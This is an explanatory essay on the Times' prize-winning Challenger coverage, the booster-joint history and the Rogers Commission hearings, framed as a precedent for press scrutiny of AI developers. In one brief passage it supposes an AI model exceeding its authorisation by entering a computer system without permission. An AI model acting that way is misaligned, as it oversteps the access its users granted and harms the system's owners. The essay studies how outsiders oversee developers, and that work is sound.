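# Press Coverage of the Challenger Disaster as a Precedent for Reporting on Safety at AI Developers

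## The accident, the prize-winning coverage and the comparison with AI

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after launching from Kennedy Space Center in Florida, killing all seven crew members. Over the following weeks, The New York Times reported that the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) had known for years of a dangerous weakness in the shuttle's booster rockets and had kept flying it. In 1987 the newspaper's staff won a Pulitzer Prize for that coverage. The case is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because a few private companies now build systems whose faults could also do serious harm, and much of what those companies know about the faults is in internal records, as it was at NASA.

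### The booster joint and the cold

At launch, the shuttle's winged orbiter carried the crew, a large external tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen for the orbiter's engines, and two solid rocket boosters, one on each side of the tank, supplied most of the early thrust. NASA had never before launched astronauts on solid-fuel rockets. It chose them in the early 1970s mainly because they looked cheaper to develop, according to the *Report to the President* (1986) by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The commission, which conducted the official inquiry into the disaster, is usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, former Secretary of State William Rogers.

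Each booster reached Kennedy by rail in segments, and technicians stacked four segments to make a rocket. The lower rim of each segment slid into a U-shaped channel on the upper rim of the one beneath, leaving a narrow gap all the way round through which burning gas could escape. Two O-rings, rubber rings a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap, the second as a backup for the first. A layer of putty on the inner side shielded both from the heat. In one of the winning articles reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes, Philip Boffey of the Times compared an O-ring to a faucet washer, which seals more tightly as the water presses against it.

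The comparison is a good one, because the rings had to move to seal the joint. At ignition, gas pushed the putty outward, the putty squeezed the air in front of it, and the air drove the first ring into the gap. This had to happen fast, because the gas pressure also bent the joint, widening the gap by as much as 0.029 inches at the first ring and 0.017 inches at the second within about six tenths of a second. If the ring moved too late, hot gas would already be blowing past it and eroding the rubber.

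In tests for the Rogers Commission, a squeezed O-ring at 75°F sprang back five times as readily as one at 30°F. The joint that failed was at about 28°F on the morning of the launch. It was also tight, because earlier flights had slightly enlarged its two steel segments. The ring was probably pressed flat against every wall of its groove, with no space behind it for the gas to push on. In scaled-down tests, a joint that tight sealed consistently only at 55°F and above, though the investigators warned that small test rigs could not fully reproduce the real joint. The putty added uncertainty because it could hold the gas back for half a second or longer. The commission therefore blamed "a faulty design unacceptably sensitive to a number of factors", of which temperature was only one.

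The flight record also suggested a link between cold and O-ring damage. The O-rings had suffered heat damage on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, and on every launch below 61°F. But gas had got past a ring on one flight when the joint was at 75°F, and anyone who doubted the link with cold could cite that case.

The Rogers Commission traced the trouble to a 1977 test, nine years before the accident, in which engineers filled a booster case with water at high pressure and found that the joint opened, although the designers had expected it to close. That October Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". A memo he drafted in January 1979 was blunter. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded the first of a joint's two rubber O-rings by 0.053 inches, nearly a fifth of its thickness. In December 1982 NASA stopped counting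 the second ring as a dependable backup, acknowledging that the failure of one seal could destroy the shuttle. Managers did not call for a redesign or ground the fleet at that point, and as the damage grew, they raised the amount they were willing to accept.

### NASA, Morton Thiokol and the decision to launch

NASA divided the shuttle program among three centers. Johnson Space Center in Houston managed the orbiter, and Kennedy assembled and launched the vehicle. Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, where Ray worked, was responsible for the boosters.

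Morton Thiokol, a private company with a plant in Utah, built the boosters under a contract it won in 1973. NASA's evaluators had ranked its proposal last of four on design and development, but the agency's selection officials chose it because it was the cheapest, and they judged that the technical criticisms "were readily correctable". The contract was worth an estimated $800 million. It was up for renewal in 1986 and carried a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch, according to Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026), a retrospective by one of the radio reporters who covered the accident.

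In the launch-eve teleconference on the evening of 27 January, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers told Marshall that NASA should not launch until the O-rings reached 53°F, the coldest they had been on any previous flight. Marshall's managers attacked the reasoning. Brian Russell, a Thiokol program manager who took part, recalled for Michigan Public that the engineers could show that the risk was rising but were asked to prove that the rings would fail, which they could not do. Thiokol's executives left the line for about half an hour, overruled their engineers and came back with a recommendation to launch. The Rogers Commission concluded that the executives had changed their position at Marshall's urging and "in order to accommodate a major customer".

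The objections then went no higher than Marshall. Four senior officials, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle program, told the commission that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have gone ahead had they known everything. The officials were speaking after seven people had died, when it was easy to be sure. Even so, the commission's judgment matters for any argument about the press, because it means that getting the right fact to the right people might have been enough to stop the launch.

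### From the launch to the report

Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. in 36°F air, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. Less than a second after ignition, cameras caught a puff of smoke from a joint low on the right booster, then eight more, each darker than the last. The color suggested burning grease, insulation and rubber. The smoke stopped after about three seconds, perhaps because debris from the burning fuel temporarily plugged the leak. At 59 seconds a flame appeared at the same place. It burned into the external tank, hydrogen began to pour out, and at 72 seconds the lower strut holding the booster gave way. The booster swung into the tank, the fuel ignited, and the force of the air tore the orbiter apart. The Rogers Commission reconstructed this sequence from film and radio data.

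NASA began to investigate itself at once. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Reagan Names 12 for Shuttle Probe* that President Ronald Reagan worried the public would see the result as a whitewash. Six days after the accident, he handed the inquiry to a commission of outsiders, with Neil Armstrong as vice chairman. The commission had no subpoena power at first, although the White House was ready to grant it. *Executive Order 12546* (Reagan, 1986) directed the heads of federal agencies to give the commission the information it needed, as far as the law allowed, and gave the commission 120 days to report.

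The main dates run as follows.

| Date in 1986 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January | Thiokol's engineers advise against launching; their executives overrule them |
| 28 January | Challenger breaks apart |
| 3 February | Reagan creates the Rogers Commission |
| 6 February | The commission holds its first public hearing |
| 9 February | The Times publishes warnings about the seals from NASA's own files |
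| 10 February | The commission learns, in closed session, that Thiokol had at first opposed the launch |
| 15 February | Rogers announces that the decision process "may have been flawed" |
| 19 February | The Times publishes an interview with Allan McDonald, a Thiokol engineer who had argued against launching |
| 25–27 February | The commission holds public hearings on the launch decision |
| 6 June | The commission issues its report |

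By June the Rogers Commission had interviewed more than 160 people and collected almost 6,300 documents, about 122,000 pages. No newspaper could have gathered that much. But the commission did most of this work after February, and it and the press were pursuing the same facts in the same few weeks, so it is hard to say how much either relied on the other.

### What the prize was for

The Pulitzer Prizes honored the Times for "coverage of the aftermath of the Challenger explosion", including stories that identified "serious flaws in the shuttle's design and in the administration" of the space program. The prize was for explaining a disaster that had already happened, and the board did not suggest that the newspaper had warned of it.

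The board's citation also credits the Times stories only with identifying flaws, not with any results. The board did credit other winners that year with results. In the full list, The Pulitzer Prizes' *1987 Pulitzer Prizes* (1987), it wrote that reporting by The Pittsburgh Press on the medical screening of airline pilots had "led to significant reforms", and that a Philadelphia Inquirer series on the city's courts had led to federal and state investigations. A prize citation is weak evidence about cause and effect, and the board may have thought the effects of the Times stories too obvious to mention. Still, anyone who wants to cite Challenger as proof that journalism makes dangerous technology safer will need other evidence.

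It helps to be exact about what such proof would look like. An external check is any outside body or practice that can detect an organisation's failures and press it to correct them. A newspaper can be one, and so can a court, a regulator or a presidential commission. The work has four steps:

1. Someone finds a fact that the organisation has missed, played down or kept to itself.
2. Someone publishes it.
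3. A person or body with power over the organisation acts on it.
4. The organisation corrects the fault.

Each step can succeed while the next one fails. Ray and his colleagues had the essential fact about the joint by 1977, but they were writing to other insiders, and the public heard nothing. A newspaper can print a warning that officials ignore, or an official can order an inquiry and then nobody acts on its report.

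The last step can also be left incomplete. After the accident, Thiokol redesigned the joint under McDonald's direction, and NASA changed its procedures so that a contractor's objections would reach the people deciding on a launch. Yet when a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth 17 years later, investigators again found barriers inside NASA that kept safety information from getting through, as Michigan Public recounted. The habit of keeping bad news at the lower levels had either survived the changes or returned.

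### The comparison with AI companies

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the usual American examples. One general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks online, so it can fail in far more ways than a rubber seal can.

A safety failure, for a rocket or an AI model, is a harm or near-harm from the technology, or a lapse in the testing, security or management meant to prevent one. The burned O-ring of 1981 counts, although the crew landed safely. At an AI developer, the term covers several quite different kinds of failure, some easier for outsiders to see than others.

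Harm to users is the most visible kind of safety failure. If a chatbot's advice leads someone to injure themselves, the person or their family may have saved the conversation and can show it to a reporter or a lawyer. A model can also exceed its authorisation, for example by entering a computer system without permission. The system's owner may notice, but the fullest record of what the model did, and why, will usually be in the developer's logs. Weak security might let a thief copy customers' data or the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Outsiders may never learn of the theft unless the company discloses it or the stolen material turns up.

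Inadequate testing is the hardest problem to see from outside, and the closest to what happened at Thiokol. A company might cut short its tests for dangerous abilities, or release a model over the objections of the staff who ran them. If nothing has gone wrong yet, the only evidence may be a few messages and the memories of the people in the meeting. The launch-eve teleconference would have left roughly the same evidence if Challenger had reached orbit.

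Two questions remain. One is whether reporters in 1986 brought out facts that the Rogers Commission would have missed or found later, and whether anything at NASA changed because of their coverage. The other is which of the conditions behind that coverage hold for private AI companies. The explosion was public and undeniable, and it led to an inquiry backed by the president. NASA was a federal agency, so a president could order it to hand over what it knew, and its records were subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone request documents from federal agencies but not from private companies. Thiokol is a closer parallel to an AI developer, since it was also a private firm with a valuable contract to protect. But its customer was the government, and some of the most damaging papers about its joint were in NASA's files.

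## The 1986 articles and where their facts came from

The Times won its prize for ten articles that ran between 1 February and 30 December 1986. The Pulitzer Prizes reproduces them in full, so readers can trace most of the facts to the people or documents they came from. Only Boffey's article of 9 February depended mainly on leaked documents. Some of the others relied on documents that any newspaper could have requested.

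| Date in 1986 | Reporter | Main finding | Main source | NASA's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Richard Witkin | The right booster lost power about 10 seconds before the breakup | An unnamed person close to the inquiry | Would not confirm or deny it |
| 5 February | David Sanger | The boosters' fuel was meant to be at 40°F or warmer | Thiokol's spokesman; university rocket specialists | Could not explain why nobody monitored the temperature inside |
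| 9 February | Philip Boffey | NASA staff warned in 1985 that the seals could fail catastrophically | Six internal NASA documents | Officials declined to comment |
| 19 February | Sanger | A Thiokol engineer argued for hours against launching | Allan McDonald, by name | McDonald was entitled to his point of view |
| 23 April | Stuart Diamond | NASA and its contractors wasted at least $3.5 billion | More than 500 government audits, many obtained under FOIA | The audits were fair, but the faults were administrative |
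| 24 April | Diamond | NASA cut or delayed about $500 million of testing and development | The same audits | Enough protection remained |
| 22 September | William Broad | NASA had ordered parts for a better joint six months before the accident | Papers and testimony that the Rogers Commission released; interviews | The old joint had seemed adequate |
| 7 December | Broad | NASA's head had ties to Utah when he chose Thiokol, a Utah firm | State corporate records; NASA files from a House committee; interviews | The choice was "squeaky clean" |
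| 8 December | Broad | One senator called for an investigation of the contract | Senators, contractors and congressional records | NASA's head denied any bias |
| 30 December | John Noble Wilford | The United States had no coherent space policy | Officials, legislators and academics | NASA was still working out its goals |

Wilford's article surveyed national space policy and added almost nothing about the accident. Four of the other nine ran in February, when reporters were trying to learn what had destroyed the shuttle and NASA was saying very little. From April onward, reporters worked mostly from records and asked how NASA had run the program for the previous 15 years.

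### Officials and experts in the first week

NASA's engineers made quick progress after the accident but told the public almost nothing of what they had learned. Harwood's *Voyage Into History* (1986) recounts that on 29 January a Marshall official told NASA's internal review board that the right booster's thrust had begun to fall about 60 seconds into the flight. Just before the breakup, it was 85,000 pounds below the left booster's. Film showed flame coming from near a joint low on the right booster. When the board released some of the film on 1 February, NASA's press officers could call the flame only an "anomalous plume".

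Witkin's article appeared the same day. His unnamed source put the loss of thrust at about 100,000 pounds, or 4 percent, and suggested that flight controllers might have mistaken such a small change for electronic noise. This account roughly matches what the board had heard. Jay Barbree of NBC had the story before Witkin, reporting on 30 January, also from unnamed sources, that film pointed to a rupture near the joint.

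The same source gave Witkin a theory about what happened next. Witkin wrote that officials believed the flame had burned through the skin of the external tank and then through a pipe carrying liquid oxygen. That weekend, according to Harwood, NASA's engineers were discussing a break in the oxygen pipe, because the oxygen tank had lost pressure at about the same time as the hydrogen tank. The Rogers Commission later settled on a different sequence, which began with the hydrogen leak.

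Witkin's source was right about the measurement but wrong about part of the explanation. Unnamed officials often present this difficulty, because they may pass on both an instrument reading and a colleague's guess, and a reader who does not know who they are cannot judge how close they were to either. Witkin helped by making clear that the burned pipe was only the explanation officials thought most plausible.

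Sanger had a named source for the main fact in his article of 5 February. Gilbert Moore, a spokesman for Thiokol, told him the booster's solid fuel had to be between 40°F and 90°F when it fired. The air at the launch site had been close to freezing. But the limit applied to the core of a large, insulated rocket, and Moore said the air temperature did not significantly affect the core's temperature. Nobody could check this, because the rocket had no temperature gauge inside.

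Several rocket scientists suspected that the cold had cracked the fuel and that pressure changes had widened the crack, letting hot gas reach the casing. Others pointed to vibration from pressure waves in the burning fuel, a known problem in large solid rockets. The Rogers Commission traced the leak to the joint instead. The U.S. House of Representatives' 1986 report on the accident described a different vibration, in the booster's joints, which came from the rocket's sudden release from the launch pad and lasted two and a half seconds.

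They were still right to suspect the cold, although NASA told the commission two days after Sanger's article that temperature was probably not a factor. University specialists could explain what tends to go wrong in rockets of this type, but unlike Thiokol, they had not seen the inspection records for this one. The Thiokol spokesman's answer was accurate but incomplete. Sanger's article doesn't mention O-rings, or that Thiokol's own engineers had advised eight days earlier against launching. A company spokesman who is a good source for a specification can still be a poor source for anything the company would rather keep quiet.

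Other newspapers had false starts too. The Los Angeles Times' *'85 Study Saw No Peril in Rocket Seal Erosion* (1986) reported on 10 February that investigators were studying photographs that might show trouble in the external tank before any flame came from the booster. The next day Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Rogers Commission, said that the obvious explanation in accident inquiries often turns out to have a flaw, and that he would rather not take the public through each theory in turn. At the same hearing, Rogers called the press reporting "quite fair and accurate", partly to prevent friction between reporters and NASA. He was roughly correct, since the press had by then identified the right-hand booster, the flame and the cold as the things to look at, and its mistakes were mostly about how these were connected.

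### The memos of July 1985

Boffey's article of 9 February was the first of the ten to show what NASA had known before the launch. He had six documents, dating from December 1982 to December 1985. One contradicted testimony an official had given three days earlier, and the commission checked the point almost immediately.

On 6 February Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of shuttle projects at Marshall, had told the commission at its first hearing about damage to the O-rings on earlier flights. He said inspectors had found erosion on the first ring in some joints and soot between the two rings, but never erosion on a second ring. His answer implied that the second ring, the backup, had always stayed intact.

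Irving Davids, an engineer at NASA headquarters, had visited Marshall on 11 July 1985 to find out about the same damage. He reported to Jesse Moore, the agency's top shuttle official, in a memo of 17 July. In the nozzle joints, which connected the nozzle section to the rocket casing at the bottom of each booster, he counted 12 cases in which gas had eroded the first ring, and in one of them the second ring had eroded as well. In the field joints, which connected the fuel segments, he counted five cases of erosion to the first ring and one further case in which heat had affected the second ring without eroding it.

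The other memo came from Richard Cook, a budget analyst who had joined NASA that month. His superior, Michael Mann, had sent him to ask the engineers about the damage and what it might cost to fix. On 23 July Cook wrote that gas had destroyed the first ring in a nozzle joint and that the second was "partially eaten away". He added that the seals were compromising flight safety and that a failure during launch "would certainly be catastrophic".

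Boffey wrote that the two memos "appear to contradict" Lovingood, and they did. At a closed hearing on 10 February, Michael Weeks, one of Moore's deputies, told the Rogers Commission that a second ring had eroded by 0.032 inches on a flight in April 1985. Davids confirmed under oath that the erosion had happened and was the reason for his trip to Marshall.

Davids also insisted that the location mattered, because the erosion was in a nozzle joint, while the joint that leaked on Challenger was a field joint. If Lovingood had meant only the field joints, his statement would have agreed with Davids's own count, but he was asked about the booster's joints in general and did not limit his answer. Boffey also made a mistake here. He wrote that the nozzle joint was the one nearest to the flame, which made Cook's memo seem to describe the seal that had failed, but the commission suspected the next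 joint up.

NASA officials responded by attacking Cook. Mann told the Los Angeles Times that Cook had "no technical understanding" of the boosters, and criticised Cook's later reports as emotional. Weeks advised the commission to discount the memo heavily, saying Cook was new and had been picking things up in hallways. Robert Hotz, a commissioner and former magazine editor, asked Weeks to point out any errors of fact. Weeks objected to the word "catastrophic". When Rogers asked whether the memo was substantially accurate, Weeks said it was.

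The objection to "catastrophic" is weak. Boffey also had the list of critical parts in which NASA had acknowledged the same danger in December 1982, so Cook's word was no stronger than the official description. The real disagreement was about how likely a failure was, which Cook was not qualified to judge. He told the Rogers Commission on 11 February that he was not an engineer and had written down what engineers told him. Mann testified that he had gone back to those engineers in 1985 and afterwards thought the memo overstated their concern. Cook also said that he had sent his superiors a milder assessment that autumn, after hearing of a flight with no erosion.

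This shows the strength of a leaked document and its main weakness. The memos established what two people had written, and to whom, six months before the accident, so officials could not plausibly say later that nobody had known. But Boffey could not tell his readers what NASA had done in response, and he said so. Thiokol had in fact been running tests for months, and a full-scale test firing of a changed joint was due in the week of the hearing. The documents also did not deal directly with cold weather, so nobody could have learned from them why the seal failed that morning.

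The two memos were also not completely independent of each other. Cook wrote his six days after Davids wrote his own, and Davids had never seen it, but Cook had gathered his information from engineers in the headquarters division where Davids worked. Documents from two offices can look like independent sources even when they draw on the same conversations.

Accounts of who leaked the papers differ. Boffey described his source as a solid-fuel rocket analyst who had worked closely with NASA's engineers, while Harwood wrote of "disgruntled employees". Cook testified that after the accident he had shown his memo only to colleagues and that he had taken no part in its publication. The Space Review's *Challenger Revealed*, a review of Cook's 2007 memoir, describes the article as based on memos Cook had written or obtained. The leaker's identity matters less than it otherwise would because NASA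 never disputed that the documents were genuine.

### An engineer who gave his name

The documents could not show what people said to one another the night before the launch, so Sanger relied on an employee account, which is what a current or former worker tells a reporter without a supporting document. McDonald, the most senior Thiokol engineer at Kennedy that night, spoke to Sanger by telephone on 18 February and agreed to be named.

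McDonald said he had argued mainly with Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall. He had kept arguing even after his own superior, Joseph Kilminster, sent NASA a letter at around 11:30 p.m. approving the launch. Thiokol's engineers had calculated that the O-rings would be at about 30°F. That was some 23 degrees colder than on a January 1985 flight that had caused the worst erosion anyone at NASA had seen.

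This was only McDonald's account, and his company stood to take much of the blame for the accident, but there were some ways to test it. McDonald said that he had given the commission detailed notes of the dispute. Mulloy himself had said a week earlier that Thiokol at first recommended against launching and then reversed its position. Mulloy had also told reporters that the flight record showed no direct correlation between temperature and damage. McDonald called this "not quite correct" but agreed that the correlation was not strong, saying only that "things got worse" in the cold. This concession weakened his case, which tends to make a witness more believable.

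McDonald could not explain why his superiors had overruled him, though he supposed they had found the evidence inconclusive. Sanger could not reach Kilminster or Mulloy to ask. A reporter with one willing witness often gets no further than this, while the commission could call everyone who had taken part and compare their answers. The commission had also heard from McDonald before the Times did, so the article gave the public information that the investigators already had.

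### Five hundred audits

Diamond's two April articles used records that had existed for years. Three sets of government auditors had been examining NASA since the early 1970s: its inspector general, who was independent of the agency's head; the General Accounting Office, which worked for Congress; and the Pentagon's contract auditors. The Times reviewed more than 500 of their audits. Most had never been public, and the newspaper obtained many under FOIA.

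The first article put the waste at at least $3.5 billion over about 15 years, based on amounts the auditors had cited. Up to $1 billion of that came from a single satellite communications system, which NASA had leased through a contractor instead of buying. Many of the other cases were small but easy to picture. NASA paid $159,000 for a cooling fan that had cost the subcontractor $5,215. Thiokol charged the government $3.6 million for 13 years' rent on a building the government had recently sold for $300,000.

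Diamond also compared NASA's old promises with its results. James Fletcher, who led the agency from 1971 to 1977, had told Congress in 1972 that each shuttle launch would cost $10.45 million. By 1986 the cost was $151 million for operations alone, about five times the promised figure after inflation. The article came out the day the Senate opened hearings on confirming Fletcher for a second term as NASA's head. He told Diamond that he had been "over-optimistic" but had not misled anyone.

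The second article, on 24 April, was closer to the accident. Diamond reported that NASA had cut or delayed about $500 million of work on testing, design and development since the start of the program. He itemised $413 million of it:

| Part of the shuttle program | Testing and development cut or delayed |
|---|---|
| Main engines | $147 million |
| Orbiter | $118 million |
| Launching and landing | $70 million |
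| Solid rocket boosters | $68 million |
| External tank | $10 million |

NASA had dropped at least $110 million of the "cut or delayed" work outright by 1976, but it postponed some of the rest to a later stage of the program. Delay had its own risks, because NASA was building equipment before it had finished testing the parts, and any fault would then be expensive to correct. The agency's comptroller accepted that the shuttle had been less "thoroughly endowed with test hardware" than earlier spacecraft.

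Diamond argued that waste had left NASA short of money, that the agency had responded partly by testing less, and that less testing had made the shuttle less safe. He had good evidence for parts of this argument. In 1977 congressional auditors warned that dropping tests of the tires, brakes and landing gear could lead to the loss of a shuttle and its crew. Auditors also found that a subcontractor had falsified X-rays to hide bad welds on Challenger itself, but only after former employees of the firm tipped them off.

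There is no such evidence for the booster joint. Diamond said the auditors had not mentioned it, either in their criticism of NASA's management or in their lists of cancelled tests. NASA's officials accepted that the audits were generally fair but denied that the failings had affected safety. Albert Kelley, a former NASA project manager, told Diamond that this distinction was unreal, since very few decisions outside a laboratory are purely technical. That may be true in general, but the joint is a poor example of a fault missed for lack of tests, because engineers had found it in the water-pressure test of 1977 and NASA then mishandled the result.

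As evidence, the audits had an advantage over almost everything the Times had printed in February. Auditors had written nearly all of them before the accident, so hindsight could not have coloured their criticism. They were also official, and NASA had already had its chance to answer them. But auditors mostly look at money and procedures. A reporter could read all 500 audits and learn that Marshall kept poor track of defective parts without learning that one part was likely to kill a crew. Even so, these articles reported on budgetary matters, which the Rogers Commission left out of the official inquiry because it decided they were outside its mandate.

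### The fix that NASA had already ordered

By September the commission had finished its report and released its documents and hearing transcripts. Broad used these and dozens of interviews to write the history of a component that engineers called the capture feature.

The capture feature was an extra metal lip, about an inch long, on the upper half of the joint. It gripped the lower half and kept the gas pressure from bending the two apart. Frederick Policelli, an engineer at Thiokol's rival Hercules, sketched the idea in December 1981. At the time NASA was planning a lighter booster with walls of carbon fibre, which would bulge more than steel under pressure and bend the joints further. Hercules won the contract for the new casings in May 1982, partly because of the lip. Ray, the engineer who had objected to the original joint since 1977, was the main supporter of the lip at Marshall.

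NASA kept flying steel boosters without the lip, known as the capture feature. From April 1983 it used a lighter steel casing with thinner walls, which made the bending worse. Tests of the carbon-fibre version in late 1984 and early 1985 convinced Marshall's engineers that the lip worked. In June 1985 they discovered the eroded second ring from the April flight, and the following month Marshall and Thiokol ordered 72 new steel casings with enough extra metal for the lip. A briefing paper from August 1985 gave August 1988 as the earliest date for a flight with the lip. After the accident NASA sped up the work, and in August 1986 it presented the lip as the main element of its redesigned joint.

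Boffey had already mentioned a "capture feature" in February without being able to describe it, and Cook had discussed it at the public hearing two days later. Broad added the history and, most importantly, the order for the casings. Rogers had steered his colleagues away from the subject at a closed hearing because he thought it had no bearing on Challenger's last flight. The Rogers Commission reprinted Davids's memo, which includes the feature as one proposal for keeping the second ring in place. But according to Broad, the text of the commission's report mentioned neither the capture feature nor the 72 casings.

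NASA's critics took the order as proof that officials had called the shuttle safe in public while quietly repairing a fault they knew was serious. Thomas Moser, a senior official at headquarters, replied that NASA had considered the joint "marginal but adequate" and had simply seen a chance to improve it. James Kingsbury of Marshall said that nobody had recognised how weak the joint was.

The evidence is mixed. Weeks had told a congressional hearing in June 1986 that NASA ordered the casings "because we knew the rotation problem was serious", which is hard to reconcile with Kingsbury's account. But Jesse Moore had told the commission in February that NASA bought some parts early in case the tests went badly, and that to his knowledge it had not decided to use the capture feature across the program. Cook had likewise noted, in a memo sharply critical of Marshall written six days after the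 accident, that NASA had not yet accepted the feature for its steel boosters. Ray, who had more reason than most to complain of delay, said the engineers had wanted to be certain it would not accidentally make the joint worse.

Broad's records therefore show that NASA took the fault seriously enough to spend money on fixing it, but not that anyone expected a disaster and concealed it. They also raise a question for NASA that Neil Armstrong had anticipated in the closed hearing, when he told his fellow commissioners that people would ask why the joint was safe to fly, "and if it was, why were you fixing it?"

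Working from a large official archive, Broad could follow one decision through five years and two companies, and compare what officials said in private with what they said in public. But he could do this only because a presidential commission had collected and released the papers, and by then almost eight months had passed since the accident.

### Fletcher, Utah and the contract of 1973

In December Broad revisited the award of the booster contract to Thiokol. Fletcher had made that decision, and in 1986 he was running NASA again. Thiokol's plant was in Utah, where Fletcher had been president of the state university before he joined the agency.

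Broad found in Utah's corporate records that in 1965 Fletcher had joined the board of Pro-Utah Inc., a group that lobbied for business in the state. The public record of his 1971 Senate confirmation hearing also listed him as a member of the group's executive committee. Other details came from NASA files marked "sensitive", which a House committee made available. Two former Thiokol employees had held senior positions on the board that evaluated the bids. One of them, Richard Brown, led the scoring of the bidders' management, a category in which Thiokol came first. The General Accounting Office had found in 1974 that NASA put Thiokol's price advantage over Lockheed, the runner-up, at $122 million when it was $54 million.

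Fletcher said he did not remember belonging to Pro-Utah and that he had chosen Thiokol on the merits. Broad reported no sign that Fletcher had gained financially. Most of the next day's article covered the argument over who should build future boosters and the reactions of three senators. Albert Gore of Tennessee said he would ask for an investigation, and Jake Garn of Utah called the charge of bias nonsense.

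Corporate and congressional records can prove that a connection existed and when, but not that it influenced anybody. For evidence of influence, Broad had to rely on the opinions of critics, some of whom had an interest in the matter. Aerojet, one of the losing bidders, had warned NASA in 1973 that trusting an O-ring was "largely a matter of faith". It deserves credit for the warning, but in 1986 it was also trying to sell NASA its own one-piece booster.

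The link between favouritism and the accident is even weaker. Aerojet was the only one of the four bidders to propose a rocket without joints. Lockheed, which the evaluators ranked first on design, had proposed a segmented booster, as Thiokol had. If Fletcher had followed that ranking, Challenger would still have flown on rockets with joints, though possibly better ones.

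## What the official record shows about the stories' effect

On 10 February 1986, the day after Boffey's article appeared in the Times, the Rogers Commission questioned NASA officials about it in private. The transcripts of that session and later ones are the best evidence of how the Times affected the inquiry. Its reporting changed the inquiry mainly by bringing the right people together sooner than NASA had planned, although the most important fact disclosed at that first session had not been in the newspaper.

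### From the Sunday article to the closed hearing

William Graham, NASA's acting head, learned at about 1:40 p.m. on Saturday, 8 February, that the Times had internal documents about the booster seals. He telephoned Rogers to warn him. Rogers asked NASA for all its records on the seals, and he called a closed session for Monday and a public hearing for Tuesday. Harwood also attributes Rogers's request for the records to the article.

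According to the Rogers Commission's transcript, Rogers told the officials on Monday that the press reports had created an "unpleasant, unfortunate situation" and that he did not want to have to "ask for everything in advance". He said the leaked papers went "right to the heart of the matter", so he would have expected NASA to be eager to present them at the hearings on the previous Thursday and Friday. Graham handed over what his staff had found so far. He had also ordered a technical team to check all of NASA's testimony word by word, including what officials had already told the commission, and to correct anything misleading.

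Michael Weeks, the deputy to NASA's shuttle chief, had arranged his briefing in the order in which the Times cited the six documents. Rogers eventually told him to "forget the New York Times" and talk about NASA's own papers. Cook had sent his warning memo to the budget office, and it reached the people who ran the shuttle only after it was leaked to a reporter. Weeks had first seen it the day before the briefing. His superior, Jesse Moore, said that his office had learned of it from the newspaper, "just like you".

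The leak also widened the search. David Acheson, a lawyer on the commission, pointed out that The Washington Post had just published several theories of the accident. He wanted NASA to turn over any internal letters about those theories before another newspaper got hold of the letters. Graham agreed to have his staff go through the files on the boosters, then the external tank, the orbiter and the ground equipment.

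### How the commission learned of the dispute

Late in Monday's session, Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked whether NASA had any internal correspondence about how the O-rings worked. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, mentioned some test results. William Lucas, Marshall's director, then reminded him of a discussion with Thiokol shortly before the launch.

Mulloy described the launch-eve teleconference at length. He said Thiokol had pointed out that no O-ring had flown colder than 53°F and that Challenger's would be outside that experience. He said that after hearing the discussion, "we all concluded that there was no problem". He did not say that Thiokol had recommended against launching. Ride explained that she had read in the Times about memos on O-ring damage and wondered whether similar memos existed about the cold.

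The conversation had moved on when Mulloy told Rogers that Allan McDonald wanted to make a point. Moore had brought McDonald and three other Thiokol employees to the session. McDonald said that Thiokol had first recommended not launching below 53°F. Rogers asked him to stand up and say it again, louder. McDonald added that Thiokol had reversed its recommendation after NASA called the temperature data inconclusive. But he had been in Florida during the company's private discussion in Utah and did not know who had made the final decision.

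Accounts of the inquiry give different dates for McDonald's disclosure, partly because he told the story more than once, first in private and then in public.

| Date in February | Speaker | Setting | What he told the commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Mulloy | Closed | Thiokol raised the cold, and everyone concluded that there was no problem |
| 10 | McDonald | Closed | Thiokol first advised against launching below 53°F, then reversed itself |
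| 11 | Cook | Public | His 1985 memo set down what engineers had told him about the seals |
| 14 | Mulloy | Closed | Thiokol's head of engineering advised against launching, its program manager backed him, and the company reversed itself after a private discussion |
| 25 | McDonald | Public | He had wanted the engineers, not the program managers, to make the decision |

McDonald almost certainly made the first disclosure on Monday, 10 February. According to the Rogers Commission's transcript of its 14 February session at Kennedy, Rogers said he had lost track of the date, but Alton Keel, the commission's new executive director, read McDonald's words aloud and dated them to that Monday.

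Mulloy's account on 14 February included the recommendation against launching, which he had left out on Monday, 10 February. If McDonald had not spoken up that Monday, the commissioners would have gone home believing that nobody had objected. Mulloy himself told Rogers that McDonald wished to speak, so it would be unfair to conclude that Mulloy was trying to conceal the dispute. But his summary that day favored his own side, and the commissioners had no way of knowing it.

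### From overseeing to investigating

Keel later called the session of 10 February the turning point of the investigation, according to Harwood. It can't have felt like one at the time, because near the end, well after McDonald had spoken, Rogers told NASA's officials that "it is your investigation" and that the commission did not want to intrude on it. He also decided not to question Thiokol's people at the public hearing the next day, because McDonald could report the company's decision only secondhand and Rogers wanted to hear from the executives who had made it.

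They appeared on 14 February. Jerry Mason, who ran Thiokol's operations in Utah, said his staff had disagreed and that the only recommendation everyone could accept was a launch at 53°F or warmer. Joseph Kilminster, McDonald's superior, acknowledged that Thiokol had never test-fired a booster with the joint colder than 47°F, although NASA had cleared the shuttle to fly in air as cold as 31°F. Tests on a small rig had detected no leak at 30°F, but Thiokol's engineers thought the rig's instruments were not sensitive enough. About 30 people had taken part in the teleconference. As far as Mulloy knew, nobody had recorded it, so the commission asked for everyone's notes.

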